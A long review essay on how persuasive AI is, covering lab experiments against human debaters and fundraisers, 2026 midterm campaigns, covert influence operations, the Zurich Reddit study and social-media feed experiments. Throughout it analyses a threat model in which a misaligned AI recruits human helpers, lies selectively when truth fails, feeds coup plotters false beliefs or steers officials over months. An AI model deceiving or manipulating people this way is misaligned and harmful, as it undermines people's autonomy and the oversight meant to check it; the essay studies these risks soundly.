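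The contest's rules suited the AI. Everyone had to write, which canvassers don't usually do, and this may be why the canvassers did worse than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI text, so persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers as a human campaigner normally would. Nor could they type while they waited for a reply. Everyone was also a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade, whereas a lobbyist may have known a senator for twenty years. The experiments therefore show that AI beats experts in short written conversations between strangers. That covers much of what an AI like Sable does from hiding, but not face-to-face lobbying between people who know each other.

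### Speed and quantity

The elite debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The team suspected that the AI's whole advantage came from fitting far more information into the same conversation, so they tried to close the gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

The researchers first tried to help the humans. They had 43 of the debaters spend eight hours with a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards the debaters made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. They were also about one point more persuasive, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

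Then the team shortened the AI's messages to about 55 words and delayed each one by about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants rated its arguments as much weaker and said they learned much less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

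The average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI. Once the team controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no clear difference.

This is good evidence that quantity matters, though the test changed the messages' length, speed and number of claims at once. The experiments cannot separate several possible explanations. People may be swayed by the extra facts, or may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. More arguments also make it more likely that one of them suits the reader. Getting a long reply instantly may also leave people less time to think of objections.

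Even when slowed to human speed, the AI was as persuasive as world-class debaters who had prepared for weeks. There are only a few such debaters, but a company can run thousands of copies of an AI at once.

But being even faster would not make an AI much more persuasive. In these experiments, persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If the pattern continued, another four would take roughly 115 claims, or nearly 6,000 words at the AI's usual length per claim, which most people would need over 20 minutes to read. A superintelligence that was vastly better at changing minds would need some other advantage, such as knowing which single fact would matter most to a particular person. These experiments neither rule that out nor provide evidence for it.

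### Accuracy

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims made by the AI models, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, almost twice the average.

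Falsehoods don't seem to be what makes the AI persuasive. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't any more persuasive. An AI that has to keep producing claims probably runs out of solid ones and starts using weaker ones. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's results fit this explanation, because their chatbot was very persuasive and a professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of its claims as true.

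However, in the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that people felt they had learned just as much from them. The researchers also found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that it had lied to them. A misaligned AI could therefore stick to the truth when that was enough to persuade someone and lie when it wasn't, at least in a single conversation with someone who doesn't check its claims.

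All of these researchers call what they measure persuasion. In the strict sense of the word, which Simon (2026) also uses in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the experiments measure a mixture of persuasion and manipulation, and the published effects do not separate the two. A participant has been persuaded if a true statistic changes her mind, but misled if she believes an invented one, even if the model did not set out to deceive her.

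### Signing petitions and giving money

A person can fully agree with a message and still not act on it. In step 3 of Hinton's argument, the AI gets people to work for it, so their actions matter more than the ratings they give on a scale.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as pig farming, facial recognition and the voting system. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. The researchers instructed the models to get people to sign without revealing this aim. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website and pressed the button.

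In September 2025, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. When the team repeated the experiment in March 2026 with newer models, different instructions and some different petitions, the increase was 19.7 points. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) cites AISI's review as showing that about 21% of people signed without the persuasive conversation and about 40% signed with it.

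The instructions that changed people's opinions most weren't the ones that got the most people to sign. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was very effective at changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight approaches for getting signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the approaches increased it by 23.7. Across versions of the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. They compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. But if the result holds, experiments on opinions are a poor guide to what an AI can get people to do.

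Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. An AI that needs helpers might therefore not have to change anyone's mind. It could look for people who already like its stated purpose and encourage them to act, which is much easier than persuading opponents.

The last of the four experiments with human experts tested persuasion to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each talked to people who had just earned a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The median conversation lasted ten minutes.

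Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

This result is striking because the canvassers were raising money for a cause they knew well, but donors could lose at most £1, from a bonus they had received minutes earlier. Nobody had to take out a bank card or agree to pay every month. The team also didn't test a slowed-down AI here, so it is unclear whether speed explains the AI's lead in fundraising. The petition results suggest it might not, since facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures.

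Signing a petition or giving away 20 pence is also much easier than giving a misaligned AI the help it would need. An engineer who gives an AI access to a restricted system could lose her job or go to prison, and she could ask colleagues first. The experiments show that a short chat can get many people to do something small that they already half wanted to do. We don't yet know how quickly the effect shrinks as requests become more demanding or risky.

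### How long the effects last

An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have to influence them for years. In the *Science* experiments, people still showed 36–42% of the original change of opinion a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to the human experts and the AI. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

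The AI's effect on opinions was small by then, but the fact that some of it lasted makes it harder to argue that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Most of the effect of those 15 minutes with the AI had disappeared within a year. The conspiracy experiment is the exception, since its effect had not visibly faded after two months. Its chatbot argued against the specific evidence behind each person's belief, and someone who has seen that evidence refuted may find it hard to return to the belief. People also hear new arguments about taxes and immigration every week, but they may never again discuss their conspiracy theory with anyone who knows the details.

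A single conversation is a poor model for some of the situations that worry people most, such as the one in *AI 2027*, where officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day and each conversation begins before the effect of the last has worn off. Repetition might sustain or strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the AI's arguments and stop listening. The researchers leave this question to future work. They also paid their participants to take part. Outside an experiment, an AI first has to get people to talk to it, which is a large part of the difficulty in real election campaigns.

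## AI persuasion in elections and influence campaigns

Voters, unlike the paid participants in those experiments, have not agreed to talk with an AI. The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI on a large scale, so they are a good place to look for evidence of whether AI persuades people who didn't ask to hear from it.

### Adverts and text messages

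Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of these adverts. Two weeks before the vote, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice of AI use. But total spending on political adverts had passed $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*), so AI adverts made up less than 3% of it.

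They also had little in common with the chatbots in the experiments, because a video can't respond to a viewer's reasons. Using AI to make an advert mostly just makes it cheaper to produce.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat, was among the most frequent targets of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people), and he won his Senate race in Texas. His win is only weak evidence that deepfakes don't work, since his opponents may have made so many of them because he was doing well.

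AI text messages are much closer to what the researchers tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns give a language model approved material and let it hold thousands of conversations a day. The model records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used such a chatbot despite being "personally pretty against AI", because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. Some people in the political texting business expect the technology to transform campaigns, but others say in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that campaign texts are annoying and AI won't improve them.

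One campaign's figures support the doubters. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, writes that only 1.7% of the voters the campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, though an hour of texting can include long pauses. At these rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 of these longer conversations.

### What polls and results can reveal

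Tadepalli also argues from the election results that AI messages did not change many minds. If they had, there should have been a late swing towards the party that sent most of them, and the polls should have missed part of it. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI adverts, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a small one. If AI adverts had moved the vote ten points towards Republicans after the last polls, something else must have moved it about 14 points the other way, and it is hard to think what. But if the adverts gained Republicans only half a point, the polls would have been wrong by four and a half points without them instead of four. Nobody could tell the difference, because polls are often wrong by several points for ordinary reasons, such as misjudging who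 will turn out.

Comparing polls with results also misses any effect adverts had before the polls were taken. If an advert changes someone's mind in September, that person gives pollsters the new answer in October, and the poll and the result agree. Rogelberg had reported $137 million of spending on AI adverts by 21 October. If that figure and Deck's total count the same things, campaigns had spent almost three quarters of the money by then, and the final polls would already have included much of any effect.

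Ordinary adverts could also have hidden a late effect from AI adverts. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, 93% of advertising money in Georgia's Senate race between 12 and 25 October supported the Democrats, as did 84% in North Carolina's. This imbalance could have caused any late movement towards Democrats in those states, even if AI adverts were moving voters slightly the other way.

A campaign could get a much better answer by choosing at random which voters receive its messages and comparing them with the rest, but small effects would still be very hard to measure. In an evenly divided electorate, a researcher needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, and about 3.9 million in each group for the same chance of detecting a tenth of a point. The midterms therefore rule out a decisive effect of AI adverts as campaigns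 used them in 2026, but they can't show that the effect was zero.

### Attention, trust, belief and action

A message from a stranger changes what someone does only if that person pays attention to it, trusts the sender enough to consider it, comes to believe it, and then acts on it. Experiments ensure that participants pay attention, and they help with trust because people tend to trust what a research project shows them. An election campaign has to achieve all four steps itself, and it loses people at each one.

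Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 voters and gets the 1.7% reply rate, so 1,700 people answer. The other rates in this example are hypothetical. Half of those who answer trust the chatbot enough to consider what it writes, and one in five of these 850 people decides to support the candidate. That makes 170 people, or a tenth of everyone who replied, which would be a very good result for a canvasser. If half of them still support the candidate on election day and vote, the campaign gains 85 votes from 100,000 people, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a chatbot that persuaded everyone who replied could not have gained more than 1,700 votes.

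Small gains can still be worth paying for. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. In an electorate the size of Florida's in 2000, the rate in the example would produce about 5,100 votes, nearly ten times the margin that decided the presidency. But the opposing campaign can buy the same chatbot, and the votes it gains would cancel many of these.

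A misaligned AI looking for helpers has an easier task than a campaign because it can ignore everyone who doesn't reply. If one in 50 of the 1,700 people who answered took on a paid job for it, it would have 34 helpers, more than Sable needs for its barn. A reply rate far too low to win an election may therefore be enough for recruitment, unless the AI needs particular people, such as the engineers at one data centre.

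### An assistant that steers its users

People use popular chatbots every day, so the companies that run them can reach people without texting strangers. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Many people noticed, but a company might steer its users more subtly.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested stealth persuasion with their own ChatGPT-like assistant. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the assistant, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever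 the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, but at the end one of those two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When people were asked whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted support by about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

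The assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the group, although the researchers had picked a subject connected to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the users had come across the subject. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, and by the end of the study 60% of users had come across it.

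The arguments were also weak when they did appear. Users whose habits gave the assistant many more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as the users with the fewest, but their opinions moved no more. Basic income came up only in passing, in sentences totalling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation devoted to it.

Even with this restrained approach, users in the group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they didn't trust it less or use it less during the experiment. A company could make its model argue more forcefully, or train it specifically to persuade, but then more users might notice. Velez and colleagues expect a hidden campaign to do even worse on a subject that already divides people.

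One of their side experiments had a different result. They paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, and for some users they gave it hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. The slant was hidden here too, but the subject was certain to come up. An assistant may therefore have considerable influence on the questions its users raise but little on others.

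### Fake accounts and the Breakout Scale

In a covert influence operation, a government or other group tries to sway the public while hiding who is behind the messages. Such operations once needed offices full of people to write posts, but AI can now write them for almost nothing.

OpenAI published its first report on operations that used its models in May 2024. It described five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and rated them on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo had devised in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts:

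| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities or several platforms, but not both |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a change in policy, another concrete response or calls for violence |

None of the five got beyond category 2. Tadepalli points out that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

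More recent reports show wider use of AI but not greater success. AISI wrote in December 2026 that propagandists were using AI to produce material quickly in many languages, and that extremist groups were using it to recruit. It added that such cases do not show how effective the influence is. Tadepalli writes that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed a single mind, which is a reasonable guess, but no one has measured their effect.

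The Breakout Scale measures reach, so it can miss other kinds of influence. It gives a high rating to a post that millions of people see, even if nobody believes it, and the lowest rating to a private message that wins over a general. OpenAI can also investigate only the operations it detects, and a careful group could avoid detection by running an open model on its own computers. The record is good evidence that text that costs little to produce doesn't attract an audience by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about patient operations with a handful of targets.

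### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Over several months ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the researchers' draft paper reported that these earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

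They also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a counsellor for victims of abuse, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers couldn't check these stories, and people are more hesitant to dispute a stranger's trauma than a stranger's statistics. At least part of the effect was therefore probably manipulation, but the experiment can't show how much. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment and users protested.

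Linch argues that the lack of ethics makes the experiment more realistic, since an AI trying to take power wouldn't follow research rules either. Linch also contrasts the result with an OpenAI test, in which paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile, and suspects that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do. But the two percentiles aren't comparable, because OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments, whereas the Zurich team counted people who announced that they had changed their minds.

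Nobody on the forum had agreed to talk to an AI, but all of the posters had asked to have their minds changed. Because the experiment tested undisclosed AI on people who were already listening and willing to reconsider, it doesn't show that AI can win the attention of people who would rather be left alone. Getting that attention was the campaigns' main problem in the midterms.

### How far could persuasion go?

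*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, uses "persuasion" to include lying, emotional pressure and changing what people think others believe, so the term covers manipulation as well. Linch thinks AI is likely to become much better than the best humans at all of this. Linch's examples are an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics and one substantially better than Zhou Enlai, China's premier under Mao, at diplomacy. Reaching that level would not require an argument that nobody could resist, or anything like hypnosis.

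A skilled manipulator may not need to change what people want. Suppose ten generals would each join a coup only if they expected the other nine to join. An AI that advises all of them could tell each one that the others had already decided to join. Each general would then have a reason to join without changing his mind about whether the coup is a good idea, and the lie would become true once they all did.

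Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* gives a reason to expect AI to become more persuasive. Some strategies work only after a great deal of trial and error on a particular kind of person. No human has enough conversations for that, but an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. So far, the reply-picking system in the *Science* experiments, which learned this way, has made only a modest difference. A larger system might do better, but it would need data on whether people had really changed their minds, which is much harder to collect than replies.

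Tadepalli and Simon put more weight on getting people to listen in the first place. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the hard part, and Tadepalli points out that a real canvasser first has to stop people from shutting the door.

Linch agrees that in the real world current AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion, and points out that industries that depend on persuasion have not adopted AI unusually fast. The two sides disagree mainly about whether attention and trust are outside limits on persuasion or part of the skill. Clinton didn't have to wait for voters to sign up for a conversation, because he was very good at making people want to listen to him. If AI can learn to do that, the low reply rates of 2026 only show that it hasn't yet. However, people have limited time, so if everyone has a charming AI, those AIs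 will have to compete for attention.

Linch has also become somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated. That weakens Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion would come well before general superintelligence. If the two arrive close together, a very persuasive AI could depend on people for only a short time.

### Would people become more stubborn?

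People might learn to resist AI persuasion, as most have learned to ignore scam emails that promise a fortune. After a few years of persuasive chatbots, they might distrust any stranger who writes fluently. Velez and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which AI was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, and in which a short lesson about AI gave some protection. If distrust spreads far enough, people will also be less likely to believe honest messages.

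But people may also resist AI less than they resist each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's opinions were fixed, so there seemed little point in trying to change them. Hardly anyone has deep convictions about when to exercise, and people might argue back much harder about abortion or their own jobs.

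### An AI that already has people's attention

Some of the sceptics' points would hardly apply to Agent-5, the AI in *AI 2027*. Officials talk to it for hours a day, so reply rates are irrelevant. They also ask it about the decisions it is trying to influence, so, unlike the assistant in the basic-income experiment, it doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise them. They have good reason to trust it because its advice has usually been right.

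Officials may still resist an AI's persuasion, because they have rivals, advisers and sometimes strong convictions, and would risk their careers by following bad advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could overcome this resistance by also influencing an official's allies, voters and news, until everyone the official might consult had heard the same story. The danger depends more on whether anyone can contradict the AI than on how clever its arguments are. It is plausible if one AI, or several that cooperate, handles most of the information a government uses, but much less plausible if officials can turn to independent AI systems and to people who don't rely on AI.

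### How AI developers treat manipulation

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They disagree about whether to include manipulation.

OpenAI made persuasion one of the four risk categories in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The highest level, "critical", described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category. It said the framework was for severe harms of a specific kind, such as the deaths of thousands of people, and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including by investigating influence operations and prohibiting the use of its products for political manipulation.

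Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires developers who sign its safety chapter to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed that chapter, agreeing to assess a risk that its own framework no longer tracks.

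A model that moved opinions about tax policy by ten points in an experiment would not cross Google DeepMind's threshold on that basis alone, because the threshold also requires severe harm. The threshold refers to change over the course of a person's interactions with the model, so a developer that tested only single short conversations would miss the kind of influence Agent-5 has over officials, which builds up over months of useful advice.

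## Social media feeds: how much they capture attention and change beliefs

Political campaigns in 2026 struggled to get voters to answer a text message, but social media companies already have people's attention. More than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day, according to *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's (2026) summary of their research for the Brookings Institution. Ranking algorithms determine what many of them see first. Researchers have run randomised experiments on feeds for more than a decade, including one with 61 million people.

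Both sides of the debate about AI manipulation cite these experiments, partly because "control" can mean at least five things that researchers can measure separately:

1. Reach: how many people see the feed.
2. Time: how much of their day it takes up.
3. Movement: how far it shifts what they believe or do.
4. Duration: how long the shift lasts.
5. Direction: whether the operator can choose which way people move.

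Slot machines take up a lot of some people's time without changing how they vote. Step 3 of Hinton's argument depends mostly on movement, duration and direction, because an AI that needs workers has to get them to do particular things for years.

### How a feed ranks posts

The simplest kind of feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement optimisation instead, which means choosing what users see so as to increase clicks, time spent or return visits. X (2026), the platform formerly called Twitter, publishes the code behind its "For you" feed. It works roughly like this:

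1. The system collects recent posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model looks at what the user has liked, answered and shared before, and predicts how likely they are to react to each post in various ways.
3. The system multiplies each of these probabilities by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals and shows the ones with the highest scores.
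5. It records how the user reacts and uses this for the next predictions.

The score of a post is therefore

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight of that reaction. Reactions that X wants to avoid, such as reporting a post, have negative weights.

X added the weights it was really using on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. The model predicts about 60 reactions in all, but four are enough for an example. Here are three invented posts, all from accounts that the user follows:

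| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult aimed at a politician | 6% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.243 |
| A guide to claiming a tax refund | 4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.177 |
| An acquaintance's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.147 |

The photo is by far the post the user is most likely to like, but it ranks last. The insult ranks first because the user may well reply to it. If the predicted chance of a report rose from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, the insult would score only 0.126 and rank last instead.

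X can also change the order by changing a weight. It adds 15 to the weight of a reply when the author and the user follow each other. If the user and the author of the holiday photo followed each other, the photo's score would rise to 0.297 and it would come first.

The published weights apply to predictions of what one user will do, not to the number of likes or reports a post already has. Some users wrongly concluded from the weights that one report cancels out 468 likes. The weight for reports is very large because reports are so rare that predictions of them would otherwise make no difference.

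X often changes the weights its feed gives to different reactions. Going by the figures in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a reply had 54 times the weight of a like in the code that Twitter released in 2023. By August 2026 it had ten times the weight. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 by December. None of these reactions is about politics, but a higher weight on replies helps a party if its supporters write posts that get more replies.

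### Do people spend more time than they want to?

People may spend two hours a day on their feeds simply because they enjoy them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults to test whether feeds take up time that people would rather spend on something else. An app on the participants' phones measured how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

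The researchers paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit.

Other participants got a tool that let them set daily limits for their own apps. It was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's average app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants would have paid $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that at least some of them had been using apps for longer than they intended.

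Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The figure was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), also reports that people are partly unaware of these problems.

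By this estimate, people with perfect self-control would still have spent more than two thirds as much time on their apps. The estimate may understate how much poor self-control adds to the time people spend on today's feeds, because short videos have become far more common since 2020. It also comes from adults who chose to take part in a study of phone use, and Allcott and colleagues get a higher estimate of that effect when they adjust the sample to match the American population.

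Other experiments paid people to leave a platform. Before the American midterm elections of 2018, Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues offered Facebook users money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and most were willing to do it for about $100. Leaving freed up around an hour a day and improved people's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Once they were free to return, they used Facebook over 20% less than the control group. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar measure by about 0.05 standard deviations. Feeds do take up people's time, but many people can leave for a month in return for a modest payment.

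### The trials over addictive design

American courts have been considering whether companies are to blame for designing feeds that people find hard to stop using. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health in this way, with damages of $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

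Since then, companies have settled before juries could decide. Clausen and Fernandez (2026) report in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* that Meta settled with 47 states in August, ending a trial in Oakland, and promised to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. A second Los Angeles trial, in which two teenagers were suing Meta and Snap, was due to start at the end of October, but both companies settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. So only one trial with an individual plaintiff has ended in a verdict, while thousands of lawsuits make similar claims (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction*, 2026).

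The verdict is weak evidence about how far feeds control people in general, because the jury had to decide only whether two companies had harmed one person. Settlements are also weak evidence, because a company may settle to avoid an expensive or embarrassing trial. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts reject the science behind the verdicts. Psychiatry's main diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder. But the 31% estimate doesn't depend on that label, because it is based on what people did when they were given money or a tool to help them stop.

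### Getting people to vote and changing their mood

Taking up people's time doesn't necessarily change what they believe or do. In the largest experiment on this, published in *Nature* in 2012, Robert Bond and colleagues divided 61 million American Facebook users into three groups on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had clicked an "I voted" button. About 600,000 saw the message without the pictures, and another 600,000 saw no message.

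The researchers checked public records to see who had voted. Users who saw the message with their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw nothing. The message without pictures had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message with pictures produced about 340,000 extra votes, including votes by friends of the people who saw it.

Facebook showed the message to people of all parties, so it didn't deliberately favour either side. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that a company could show such a message only to supporters of its preferred candidate. In Florida in 2000, raising turnout by 0.39 percentage points among about 138,000 supporters of the losing candidate would have erased the 537-vote gap. A company could do this without changing anyone's political opinions. It would only need to know whom people supported, which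 social media companies can often guess.

Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock tried to change people's moods. For a week in January 2012, they hid some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. When people saw fewer positive posts, they used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by slightly less. The paper caused an outcry in 2014 because the users hadn't specifically agreed to take part. The experiment shows that the operator of a feed can choose the direction of an effect, but this effect was tiny. People may also have been matching the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different.

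### The Facebook and Instagram studies of 2020

During the 2020 presidential election, academics worked with Meta on a set of much longer experiments. In the best known, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and randomly gave some of them a chronological feed for three months while the rest kept the ranked one. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. In a companion study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third, and that didn't change attitudes either.

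Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged the first study in 2024. Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. Bagchi's team calculated that, while these measures were in force, the share of untrustworthy news in the news users saw fell by at least 24%. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. Guess and colleagues published a reply defending their conclusions.

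The criticism is strongest on misinformation, where a comparison with Facebook's ordinary algorithm would probably have made the chronological feed look better. It is unclear whether that comparison would also have shown a different effect on political attitudes, since participants' attitudes barely responded to quite large changes in what they saw. The episode also shows that Facebook could greatly reduce how much untrustworthy news people saw when it chose to.

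### Two experiments on X

Two later teams experimented on X without the company's help, and both found political effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds as they loaded (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved those posts up for some of the 1,256 participants and down for others.

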